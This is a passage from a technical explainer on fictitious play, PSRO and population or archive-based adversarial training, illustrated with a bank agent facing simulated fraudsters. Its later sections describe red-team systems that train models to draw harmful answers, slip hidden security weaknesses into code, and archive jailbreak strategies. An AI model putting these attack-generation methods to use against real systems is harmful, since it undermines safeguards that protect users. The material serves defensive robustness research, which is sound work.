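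We can cut the run into long blocks of equal length. In some blocks, at least one action is never a best response. Nobody plays it, so the players are playing a smaller game, and by the induction hypothesis the total gap grows by only a tiny amount per round. In the remaining blocks, every action on both sides is a best response at some point. Totals change by a limited amount per round, so an action that was a best response during the block is still close to the best at the end, and the totals on each side are close together. Since the agent's lowest total never exceeds the simulator's highest, the total gap is then at most a fixed multiple of the block's length, however many rounds came before. Because the total gap grows slowly in the first kind of block and is capped in the second, the gap per round goes to zero. The induction starts from games with one action per side, where there is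 nothing to exploit.

The proportions may never settle if several mixtures are equally good. In one of Moon's examples, a player with two actions gets the best possible guarantee by playing the first action anywhere between 25% and 75% of the time. Moon proves that in games like this, a player's average play never converges to a single mixture if the player starts with no history. The guarantee still holds, but a developer who waits for the proportions to stop changing may wait indefinitely.

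### How many rounds it takes

Robinson's argument implies only a slow rate of convergence. In a game with m actions on one side and n on the other, the duality gap after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). Under this bound, halving the gap could take 16 times as many rounds in a three-by-three game and more than 260,000 times as many in a ten-by-ten game. The gap in the banking example shrinks faster, as t^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that every zero-sum game has this faster rate.

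*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproves the conjecture. In its games with n actions per player, the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n), but only if an adversary breaks ties to slow the players down. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, the same games have the rate Karlin conjectured. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that rate for a broad family of rock-paper-scissors games under any tie-breaking rule, provided both players start the same way.

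Wang then linked three copies of rock-paper-scissors into a ten-by-ten game with no ties after the first round and a rate of t^(−1/3). The players stay in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and play in each copy undoes progress made in the others. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extends the idea by repeatedly enlarging a single game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, it constructs a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per side and a rate of t^(−1/k), with a computer-checked proof. So 20 actions per side are enough for t^(−1/4), and no single power of t bounds the gap in all games. It is still unknown which games have Karlin's rate.

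These games are specially built, and in Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations, games with random payoffs seemed to follow Karlin's rate. Some other rules are also faster. Fictitious play always jumps to whatever would have done best so far, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues note that a suitable penalty that discourages such jumps guarantees Karlin's rate for the average in every zero-sum game. Markakis and Santorinaios instead weight each new response to make the duality gap as small as possible, and prove a rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the game. Their method needs the gap at every step, which is easy to compute from a payoff table but very hard to measure for two language models.

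For language models, the first ten rounds probably matter more than any of these rates, because each round requires training both sides to a best response. RL-ADA's published run trained each side only twice. In the banking example, nine rounds reduce the agent's exploitability from 0.3 to 0.067, which is most of the available benefit.

The best responses in those rounds would also be imperfect. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested the effect of such imperfection in a small poker game by adding random errors to the best responses. Larger errors made the average strategy more exploitable, but it kept improving at every error level they tried.

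### When the rewards don't add up to zero

Outside zero-sum games, even the average of past play can cycle. Lloyd Shapley published the first example in 1964, a game with three actions per player. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) points out that Shapley defined the game only by how each player ranks its actions against each action of the other, without numerical payoffs. Following those preferences always leads into the same loop of six action pairs, and fictitious play never reaches the equilibrium.

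Fictitious play also converges in potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. Games in which all players share the same goal are one example. But *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number of rounds needed to converge can grow exponentially with the number of actions, regardless of how the players break ties.

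Rewarding a simulated customer for realism makes the game general-sum, but fictitious play can still converge. Suppose the simulator gets a fixed bonus for each tactic, larger for more realistic ones. The agent can't influence which tactic the simulator picks, so we could subtract the same bonus from the agent's reward without changing its best responses. The rewards would then add up to a constant again. Since fictitious play depends only on best responses, the agent's average strategy still converges to a mixture, one that guards somewhat more against the tactics with larger bonuses. A reward for the agent's formatting is harmless for the same reason.

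The argument fails when a bonus depends on what both sides do. For example, a judge who scores the customer's realism over a whole call may give a lower score because of how the agent steered the conversation. The argument also doesn't fit CoER's rewards, under which the agent can also lose by doing nothing. Robinson's theorem doesn't cover these cases, though their averages don't necessarily cycle.

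### Turning an average into one model

The theorem describes an average over hundreds of policies, but a bank wants to deploy one model. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about evolving populations in *Disc Game Dynamics*. They argue that convergence of the time average supports conclusions about the history as a whole, but few about the population at any one moment.

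The most direct solution is to save every checkpoint and pick one at random at the start of each call. This implements the average exactly, but the bank has to store and serve many copies of the model. Averaging the checkpoints' weights, as Paulus and colleagues do, gives a single model, but its behaviour may not match the checkpoints' average behaviour.

In Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play, each player has two networks. A best-response network learns by reinforcement learning from stored games, and an average-policy network learns to imitate the player's best responses from the whole of training. In their main experiments, a player follows the average-policy network 90% of the time and the best-response network 10% of the time. Opponents therefore face something close to the player's average policy, while the player still produces new examples of its best response for the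 average-policy network to imitate.

The copying has to account for how far each policy gets in a game. Suppose half of an agent's past policies hand calls over in their first reply and the other half ask questions. Only the policies that ask questions reach a third reply, so the average policy should always ask questions at that point, not half the time. Sampling whole games in the right proportions accounts for this automatically.

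The examples also have to cover the whole of training. Heinrich and Silver store them by reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed-size random sample of all the examples so far. When they kept only the most recent behaviour, training diverged.

With the full method, the average network came close to equilibrium in the small poker game. A standard reinforcement-learning agent did not, and neither did its average behaviour, which the researchers recorded without letting it affect play. They attribute this to the training data, because an agent that always plays its newest strategy sees a narrow and fast-changing set of situations. So training against the latest opponent and averaging afterwards may not be enough. In the banking example, averaging the latest-only cycle would give the ideal equal mixture, but only because the table is so symmetrical.

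In full-scale limit Texas hold'em, a version that always took the average network's most likely action lost less to a strong poker program than the average network itself did. The same shortcut would do badly in the bank. After 900 rounds, the most common habit is handing over, chosen 320 times, so the shortcut would hand over every call and its worst case would be 0.3. A developer could lose a trained mixture in the same way by running a language model at temperature zero, where it always writes the most likely next word.

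If the agent can tell callers apart, the latest model is safe to deploy, because its best response to a history containing all three tactics is a single policy that handles each caller appropriately. The bank needs the average, or something like it, only for callers who sound identical.

### Choosing which past opponents to meet

In practice, developers usually save checkpoints of the opponent and sample from them during training. CoER, IB-RL and ARLAS (another system that trains agents against injected instructions) apply versions of this to language models. Most of the rules for choosing which checkpoints to sample come from earlier work on games.

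The simplest form of fictitious self-play draws opponents uniformly from all past checkpoints. This is closest to Brown's rule, but as Samvelyan points out, it can waste many games on opponents that the agent already beats easily. The newest opponent also appears less often as checkpoints accumulate. With 100 saved, it appears in 1% of games.

A window can leave out the weakest opponents. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle, drawing each opponent uniformly from versions δv to v, where v is the newest. At δ = 1 an agent trains against only the latest version, and at δ = 0 against the whole history. The table shows each trained agent's average win rate when it played the other three agents with the same body; many matches were draws.

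| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Four-legged "ant" |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Training against the latest version came last for both bodies, though for the ant it was barely behind either window. The researchers suggest that the best window depends on how useful the early opponents are. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it, while an untrained ant is still hard to push out of a small ring. Language models probably resemble the ant, because even an untrained simulator can hold a conversation. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be luck.

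*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions to prevent what OpenAI called strategy collapse. Each past version had a quality score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, so versions that no longer posed a challenge appeared less often.

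OpenAI then used the latest policy rather than an average. The system won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against the public, if games that people abandoned count as wins. Evidently the latest policy can be very robust in a game where skill matters a great deal and players can react to each other throughout, but the result doesn't show how much the 20% contributed.

In the banking example, a 20% share of past opponents would not help. If the past simulators used the three tactics equally often, each of the first three habits scores 0.6 against them, so the habit that is best against the latest simulator is also best against the mixture, and the cycle continues at any past share below 100%. If the fourth habit is available, it scores best only when the past share exceeds a third. A small share of past opponents can therefore protect skills that are compatible with the new ones, but it may be too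 small to change a choice between conflicting habits.

DeepMind's AlphaStar used prioritized fictitious self-play, which draws opponents according to x, the agent's current win rate against each. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to set the weights. The formula (1 − x)^p favours opponents that beat the agent, more strongly for larger p, and x(1 − x) favours opponents of similar strength. Suppose the agent's win rates against three past opponents are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

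| Win rate x | Share of games under (1 − x)² | Share of games under x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 21% |

Weighting by (1 − x)² makes sense if the hardest opponent has found a real weakness. But if that opponent wins by asking for something impossible, the agent spends three quarters of its training on calls it can't learn from, so x(1 − x) is safer.

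Whether prioritizing stops the banking cycle depends on how far the agent moves between updates of the win rates. Suppose the pool holds one past simulator for each tactic, and the agent asks every caller questions. Under the (1 − x)² weighting, 74% of its calls come from hurried customers, 24% from impostors and 2% from callers with alarming stories. If the agent then trains to a best response, it switches from asking questions to acting immediately, and the cycle continues.

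Repeated small steps under these weights work better, because they amount to reducing the sum of the cubed failure rates, which penalizes one severe weakness more than several mild ones. For any single habit the sum is 0.1³ + 0.4³ + 0.7³ = 0.408, and for the equal mixture it is 3 × 0.4³ = 0.192, the lowest possible. The agent's latest policy would therefore move towards the equal mixture without any averaging. Drawing uniformly from the same pool would not have this effect, because the plain failure rates add up to 1.2 for every habit and every mixture. This argument relies on a toy example and assumes that the pool contains every tactic and that the win rates are accurate.

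Recent work combines several of these rules. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, includes an agent that plays its current self 80% of the time and otherwise plays past checkpoints, favoring those that beat it. The pool of checkpoints has a fixed size, and reservoir sampling determines which old ones are replaced. Keeping the win rates up to date requires extra evaluation games, which add computation.

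Not every comparison favours training against past opponents. In a laser tag test in *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for training agents, latest-only, uniform and prioritized training did equally well. But each agent added a past version to its pool only once every 800 of its 4,000 training updates, and the test opponent moved at random. A random opponent can't search for a weakness, so the test could hardly have detected the main benefit that past opponents are supposed to bring.

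## The case for a managed population of agents and opponents

A pool of past simulators contains only what training happened to produce. If no simulator played an impostor, the agent won't learn to handle impostors, however the old simulators are sampled. A pool can also fill with near-copies. Suppose it holds ten simulators that play hurried customers and one that plays impostors, and the agent can either act at once or hand calls over. With uniform sampling, acting at once succeeds in 85% of training calls and handing over in 63%. The agent therefore learns to act at once and handles only 30% of impostors correctly.

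The alternative is to choose deliberately which opponents to create and how often the agent meets each. Game theorists have a systematic way to do both.

### Double oracle and PSRO

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies how a robot can cross a building without being seen by an adversary's hidden sensors. There were too many combinations of routes and sensor positions to list, but the best route against any given mixture of sensor positions was fairly easy to compute. The paper calls a procedure that returns a best response an oracle. Its double oracle method uses one for each side and builds up a small version of the game, adding only the strategies that the oracles return.

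Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in which the strategies are whole trained policies. For the bank, it would work like this:

1. Play every saved agent against every saved simulator (cross-play) and record the success rates in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table as a small game. The solution is an equilibrium, made up of a mixture of saved agents and a mixture of saved simulators.
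3. Train a new agent against the simulators' mixture, drawing one simulator for each call. Train a new simulator against the agents' mixture in the same way.
4. Save both, play the missing matches, and return to step 2.

Double oracle stops when neither oracle can find a strategy that does better than its side's current mixture against the opponent's mixture. The two mixtures are then an equilibrium of the full game as well as of the payoff table. PSRO estimates the payoffs from simulated games and uses reinforcement learning as its oracle, so an improvement may still exist even when training fails to find one.

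Step 2 doesn't have to use an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues point out that putting all the weight on the newest saved policy gives the latest-opponent loop, and that equal weights give fictitious play. Part of the argument for PSRO is therefore that other weights can work better than these two.

### PSRO in the banking example

Suppose the bank starts with one agent, which acts at once (a1), and one simulator, which plays hurried customers (s1). The last column gives the success rate of the agent's mixture against whichever of the three tactics is worst for it, even if the simulator hasn't learned that tactic yet.

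| Round | Agent's mixture | Simulator's mixture | Success in the table | New policy | Agent's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | s1 | 0.9 | s3: impostor | 0.3 |
| 2 | a1 | s3 | 0.3 | a3: hands over | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1/3 a1, 2/3 a3 | 2/3 s1, 1/3 s3 | 0.7 | s2: alarming story | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2/3 a1, 1/3 a3 | 2/3 s2, 1/3 s3 | 0.5 | a2: asks questions | 0.5 |
| 5 | equal thirds | equal thirds | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |

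In round 3, the agent has learned to mix acting at once with handing over, which succeeds at least 70% of the time against both tactics seen so far. Alarming stories would cut this to 40%, so the simulator learns to tell them. The agent's new mixture then leans towards acting at once, and the simulator's leans towards alarming stories. Asking questions would succeed 80% of the time against the simulator's new mixture, so the agent learns to ask questions, after which neither side can improve.

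Near-copies don't distort the weights here. If the table in round 3 had ten hurried-customer simulators, they would split the same two thirds of the weight, and the impostor would still have one third.

PSRO reaches the ideal mixture after training four new policies, while fictitious play was still slightly short of it after 900 rounds. PSRO also finds the compromise habit that scores 0.8 against every tactic. In round 3, the agent's two saved habits each score only 0.7 against the simulator's mixture, so the agent adds the compromise habit and uses it for every call from round 4 onwards.

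However, in the version without the compromise habit, PSRO had to find every habit and tactic before it stopped. Lanctot and colleagues note that this is unavoidable in rock-paper-scissors, because the equilibrium uses all three actions. A language model could try an almost unlimited number of tactics, so the method is practical for a real bank only if fairly few of them matter.

Round 2 shows another weakness. The simulator's mixture consists entirely of impostors, so the new agent gets no practice with hurried customers, just as if it had trained against only the latest simulator. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey of the field by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, calls this overfitting to the equilibrium of the restricted game. The table may contain so few policies that its equilibrium is a poor guide to what the agent should learn next. Lanctot and colleagues reduce the problem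 by giving every saved policy a minimum share of the training games.

According to the survey, PSRO converges to an equilibrium in any finite game if each round has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists, but it can take exponentially many rounds when players have hidden information. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) adds that the guarantees don't hold beyond two-player zero-sum games. If the simulator also earns reward for realism, the agent's equilibrium strategy is a response to an opponent that gives up some attacks because they sound unnatural. A real fraudster without that incentive may do more damage.

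### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used a less formal version of this idea for StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league with twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three playable races. All twelve started from models trained to imitate human players. The researchers regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

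The researchers kept a payoff table, but they gave each agent a role that determined its opponents instead of using the table's equilibrium to choose them.

| Role | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | When it resets to the imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, favouring the hardest; 15% past exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
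| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents; earlier versions of them for half its games if it wins under 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter (6) | All past players, favouring the hardest | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | One time in four when it adds a copy |

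Main exploiters are trained to find flaws in the current main agents, and league exploiters are trained to find flaws that the whole league shares. An exploiter can have glaring weaknesses of its own, because it is used only to expose weaknesses in other agents. Resetting it makes it more likely to find a new flaw than to keep refining an exploit it has already learned.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the exploiters in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. Main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. These deliberately difficult opponents added 284 points in total, and a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 84% of games.

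But the league's agents didn't discover all their strategies from scratch. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. The researchers therefore rewarded main agents for sometimes following strategies sampled from human games, and they found human data critical to good performance. A bank would probably face the same problem with elaborate frauds, which a simulator is unlikely to produce by making small changes to ordinary calls.

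### What a league might look like at a bank

For example, the bank's main agent would be the model it plans to deploy. It can't play against itself, since agents and customers do different things, so the 35% share for self-play would go to the newest simulators. Half of its calls would come from all the saved simulators, favouring the hardest, and the rest from simulators that it used to handle but no longer can.

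The main exploiter would be a simulator that trains only against the current agent. It might find that this version skips the identity check when a caller mentions a medical emergency. The bank would save the simulator and then reset it to a model that imitates real customers, which would also limit how unnatural its language could become. The league exploiter would train against every saved agent to find flaws they all share, such as approving a large refund if the caller splits it into small ones.

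The 70% rule would need an extra check, because a simulator that makes impossible requests would defeat every agent and enter the league. Before saving a simulator, the bank could require evidence that at least one agent or human can handle its calls.

### A red-teaming game built on PSRO

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies PSRO to conversations in which a red-team model tries to get harmful answers from a blue-team model. Both models have 3 billion parameters. Each conversation has three rounds and starts with a question from a human-written dataset. A separate model gives each answer a toxicity score, which is above zero if the answer is harmful. The red team's reward is this score plus a bonus for attacks that differ from one another, and the blue team's reward is the negative of the red team's.

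Over 15 iterations, exploitability summed over both sides fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. This is progress, but Bighashdel and colleagues explain that 0.8 is only a lower bound because the best responses were approximate.

Ma and colleagues also played red and blue teams from different iterations against each other. Against the untrained blue team, training raised the red team's success rate from 40% to 70%. The untrained red team could almost never break the final blue team, and when the two final teams met, attacks succeeded about 10% of the time. Each side's gains evidently held against its opponent's earliest version, which looks more like a transitive game than like the banking example. The researchers still see signs of cyclic structure, because the spread of payoffs rose midway through training and then fell, but payoffs also spread out when some models are simply better than others.

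The population's models easily beat the baselines, which were trained against a fixed opponent. A pair of models that each train against the other's latest version would have been a more informative baseline, because it would have shown how much of the advantage came from the population rather than from having an opponent that adapts.

### Two populations of adapters

Two 2026 systems include that comparison. In both, each member of the population is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a large model whose own weights stay frozen. Many members can therefore share one base model.

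*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which four teachers write programming problems and four students solve them. A teacher's reward rises with its student's failure rate but is zero if the student never succeeds, which removes the incentive to set impossible problems. The matching rule favours pairs of similar strength. Every ten training steps, the system replaces the weakest quarter of each side with altered copies of strong members or combinations of two strong members.

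The researchers compared this population with a single teacher and student, and with one model that both writes and solves the problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems each system solved, using the students' results for the systems that have students.

| | LiveCodeBench | Average of all ten coding and maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | 16.5 | 42.3 |
| One teacher, one student | 17.3 | 45.4 |
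| Four teachers, four students | 27.4 | 45.5 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues acknowledge that, on average, nearly all the improvement came from separating the two roles. The population did far better on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, but across the other nine tests its students averaged about one point less than the single student. The population also received more training in total, because the researchers gave each adapter as much training as the single model.

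In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) study a more adversarial task, in which an attacker edits a program so that it still works but contains a hidden security weakness, and a defender reviews the edit. The attacker earns reward only if the program passes its tests and a real exploit works. Each side has four adapters, which stay frozen while the other side learns.

Their method, Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO), also uses the population to decide how much credit each model deserves. Reinforcement learning usually compares a reward with a baseline, such as the average reward, and reinforces behaviour that scores above it. Suppose two bank agents earn 0.4 and 0.2 on the same very difficult call, and the average over all calls is 0.6. Measured against that average, both did badly, and training would discourage even the better reply. PRPO compares each agent with its peer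 on the same call, so the first gets +0.2 and the second −0.2. In general, if m agents face the same situation, agent i's advantage is

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other agents' rewards)/(m − 1)

The main experiments use m = 2. GRPO also compares attempts at the same situation, but all of them come from one model. With PRPO, each attempt trains a different model, so the same budget covers more situations per model.

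Every 50 rounds, PRPO replaces the adapter with the lowest score on a measure that combines match results with how much its behaviour differs from its peers'. After training, the researchers deploy only the highest-rated defender, so training a population doesn't require deploying a mixture of models.

The next table compares defenders trained with the same budget, except the supervised one, which the others start from. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe edits caught and the share of safe edits passed, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers also ran the method on jailbreaks.

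| | Balanced accuracy on four unfamiliar programs | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.3% | 9.2% |
| Single attacker and defender | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| Population with an ordinary baseline | 62.5% | 5.9% |
| Population with PRPO's baseline | 64.8% | 4.6% |

In code review, moving from a single pair to a population added 1.1 points, and the peer baseline added another 2.3. Four independent defenders without co-training reached 62.2%, about the same as the population with an ordinary baseline. So most of PRPO's advantage there seems to come from better credit assignment rather than a wider choice of opponents. In jailbreak defence, the population accounts for 2.3 of the 3.6 points by which PRPO beats the single pair. This is decent evidence for populations, since the total budget was the same, but neither task involves a long conversation with a customer.

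Both systems also replace weak members, so a population can lose old opponents, as a single simulator can. Suppose the bank's agent has learned to hand calls over. It then handles 90% of impostors correctly, which makes the impostor simulator the weakest and the first to be replaced. The agent could later return to acting at once, and no impostor would remain to expose the mistake. Rewarding difference, as PRPO does, makes this less likely. When Pahwa and colleagues removed both the replacement step and the reward for difference, accuracy fell by 1.2 points and the attackers used a narrower range of strategies.

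### What a population costs

The number of dialogues needed for cross-play grows quickly. Ten agents and ten simulators make 100 pairings, so filling the table at 200 dialogues per pairing takes 20,000 dialogues. Adding one agent and one simulator creates 21 new pairings, or another 4,200 dialogues. For comparison, the five matches in RL-ADA's published run used 900 calls. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes filling in missing entries as computationally demanding, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies game simulation as PSRO's main computational bottleneck.

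A rough table may be good enough, though. With 200 dialogues and a true success rate of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.035. Suppose the bank in the banking example makes an error twice that size, measuring a success rate of 0.97 instead of 0.90 for acting at once with hurried customers. The agent's mixture would then guarantee 0.586 instead of 0.6, a small loss. A bank could probably start with fewer dialogues per pairing and add more where the solution depends on a close comparison.

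Lanctot and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't need a full payoff table. They train a fixed number of policies in parallel, periodically play separate games between policies drawn from the current mixtures, and use the results to update those mixtures. This method scales more easily, but it still needs some extra games, and the policies train against slightly outdated copies of one another, so the result only approximates PSRO.

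Training new best responses takes even more compute. DeepMind trained each of AlphaStar's twelve agents on 32 specialised processors for 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to train a similar league of five agents while consuming data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate.

Adapters solve the storage problem but don't reduce the number of dialogues. In PopuLoRA, each adapter takes up tens of megabytes and the shared base model tens of gigabytes, so twenty policies need little more space than one. Eight adapters generated eight times as much training data per step as the single model, but each step took only 1.31 times as long because the server could process requests for different adapters together. A bank whose processors are already busy would save less time, and it would also have to run its simulated tools and its judge for every extra call.

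Pahwa and colleagues save further computation by having several defenders review the same stored attack. This works because the attack is an edited program, which stays the same whoever reviews it. But a simulated customer responds to what the agent has just said, so each new agent needs a new conversation.

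## The case for storing past behaviour instead of past models

An edited program is still a useful test after the model that wrote it is gone. If the same is true of a conversation, the bank doesn't need to keep its old simulators. Its agent has to remember how to handle an impostor's story, and it can practise on a stored copy of that story.

Text takes up far less space than models. DACE, the jailbreak-training system built by Yu and colleagues, keeps at most 4,000 attacks, which would take up less than 20 megabytes even if every attack were the maximum length. A single 7-billion-parameter simulator takes up about 14 gigabytes. People can also read stored text. A bank that finds ten scripts for hurried customers and one for an impostor in its archive can draw equally from the two tactics, and it can delete any script that makes an impossible request. To learn the same about a set of saved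 models, the bank would first have to run them and label their output.

### How DACE stores and replays attacks

Each entry in DACE's archive holds the text of an attack that has worked, a label for its strategy, and counts of its successes and failures. The label combines one of 12 kinds of harm with one of 10 styles, such as role play or technical language, so there are 120 possible strategies. The attacker writes the label before it writes the attack.

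Training runs for ten rounds, and the attacker goes first in each. The paper's main text describes one GRPO step per turn, but its full settings use 15.

Besides its reward for beating the defender, the attacker earns a bonus for strategies that are rare in the archive. The bonus uses entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each strategy's share of the archive. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. For an attack x,

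bonus(x) = max(0, change in H from adding x / largest change in H from adding any one attack)

and the attacker gets only half of this if the attack fails.

Suppose a bank's archive holds six hurried customers, three alarming stories and one impostor. A second impostor would raise entropy the most, so it gets the full bonus of 1. Another alarming story gets 0.19, and another hurried customer gets nothing because it makes the archive less even. Dividing each entropy gain by the largest available gain keeps the bonus from fading as the archive grows, since one attack among thousands barely changes the entropy. The attacker could cheat by claiming a rare strategy while using a common one, but an independent classifier agreed with 95% of its labels at the end of training.

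DACE estimates each entry's success rate against the current defender with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, where s and f are the entry's success and failure counts. The distribution has a mean of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f) and gets narrower as the counts grow. A new entry starts with one success, so its estimated rate is 2/3. Both counts shrink by 10% at the start of every round, so the estimate for an entry that DACE doesn't replay drifts back towards 1/2 and becomes less certain. This makes sense because the defender has changed since the entry was last tested.

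At each defender step, DACE picks 32 old attacks by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number from every entry's distribution and takes the entries with the highest draws. Suppose one attack has succeeded eight times and failed twice, and another is new. The older attack has a higher estimated success rate, 0.75 against 0.67, but the new one's estimate is so uncertain that it gets the higher draw 42% of the time. The earlier system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also revisits past failures, but Yu and colleagues object that it can't distinguish an attack with one trial from an attack with ten when it sets priorities.

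The 32 old attacks join 64 fresh ones, and the defender writes four replies to each. Because GRPO scores each reply only against the other replies to the same attack, the old attacks can be harder than the fresh ones without distorting training. DACE counts a success for an old attack if any of the four replies is unsafe, and a failure otherwise. It deletes the attack when its success and failure counts add up to more than 2 and its estimate is below 0.45.

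Like the replacement of weak members in a population, this rule can remove an opponent that the agent will need again. A new entry that fails its first two replays already has an estimate of about 0.4. Against an agent that handles 90% of impostors correctly, 43% of new impostor scripts would fail two replays in a row and be deleted. The bonus partly makes up for this, because deleting impostor scripts makes impostors rarer in the archive, so the attacker earns more for bringing them back.

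### What replay contributes

Yu and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter defender, most of them with parts of DACE switched off. The first column below gives the share of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts that drew harmful replies. The second gives the results of testing each run's final defender on 4,000 attacks archived about a third of the way through that run. The third gives the share of the 120 strategies that were in the archive at the end.

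| | Harmful replies | Early attacks that still succeed | Strategies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, which has no archive | 19.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Replay only | 17.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Strategy labels and replay, no bonus | 15.0% | 9.4% | 35% |
| Strategy labels and bonus, no replay | 16.0% | 24.5% | 99% |
| Full DACE | 6.8% | 7.3% | 100% |

Replay by itself improves on MAGIC by only two points, but removing it from the full system more than doubles the rate of harmful replies. An archive seems to help much more when the attacker keeps adding varied attacks to it. Each comparison uses only one training run per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

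Without replay, early attacks succeeded against the final defender 24.5% of the time, more than three times as often as with replay. Every archived attack had worked at least once, so this could mean that the defender lost a defence or that it never fully learned one. Older attacks worked better without replay, which suggests that some of this was forgetting. Attacks from two thirds of the way through training succeeded 20.1% of the time, and attacks from the end 12.8%. With replay, the rate was about 7% or 8% whatever the attacks' age.

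But the defender with replay had probably trained on some of the prompts in this test, so it may have learned those prompts rather than the tactics behind them. New attacks from earlier attackers are a better test. In cross-play on HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, no DACE defender gave harmful replies to more than 1.9% of attacks from an earlier round's attacker. This is good evidence of retention, but the researchers don't report the same cross-play for defenders trained without replay, so we can't tell how much the archive contributed.

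The size of DACE's advantage also depends on which model judges the replies. The model that scored replies on WildJailbreak had also supplied the training reward. When GPT-4o scored the same defenders, DACE's attack success rate was 25.7%, barely better than MAGIC's 26.2%. A third judge gave 25.7% for DACE and 46.7% for MAGIC. Across the two independent judges, DACE had the lower attack success rate in 22 of 24 comparisons, so it is probably safer than MAGIC, but by an uncertain amount.

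### Retraining from the original defender

An archive also lets training restart from the original model. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which an attacker revises its failed strategies in each round, and every successful attack is stored with its strategy. The original defender, not the latest one, is then trained to refuse everything in the store. Later training therefore can't overwrite what the defender learned in earlier rounds, though each round has more attacks to train on as the store grows. A bank can't rely on refusals, so it would also have to write the right reply to every script.

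Over two rounds, the average success rate of six kinds of attack known from the start fell from 15.0% to 0.2% and then to 0.0%, so this test showed no forgetting. But the test was easy because one kind of attack accounted for nine tenths of the initial successes, and the first round stopped it completely.

The first round's attacker would have been a harder check. It succeeded on 73% of harmful requests against the original defender and 4% against the first retrained defender. The researchers tested the second retrained defender only against the newest attacker, which succeeded on 7%.

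### Condensing past policies into one

*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores whole strategies as written instructions and trains no weights. Each player starts with a written policy for a game. In each round, a language model condenses all of a player's past policies into one meant to represent an equal mixture of them. The model then writes the other player a new policy that responds as well as possible to this summary. After four rounds, each player's final policy is a summary of its own past policies.

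The experiments covered ten games and three negotiation tasks. Scores run from 0 for losing every match to 1 for winning them all. In a tournament, each method played eight others. In a separate robustness test, a model rewrote the opponent's policy ten times to exploit a frozen policy, and the frozen policy's worst result was recorded.

| | Tournament | Worst result against an adapting opponent |
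|---|---|---|
| Summary of past policies | 0.533 | 0.421 |
| Latest policy only | 0.491 | 0.374 |

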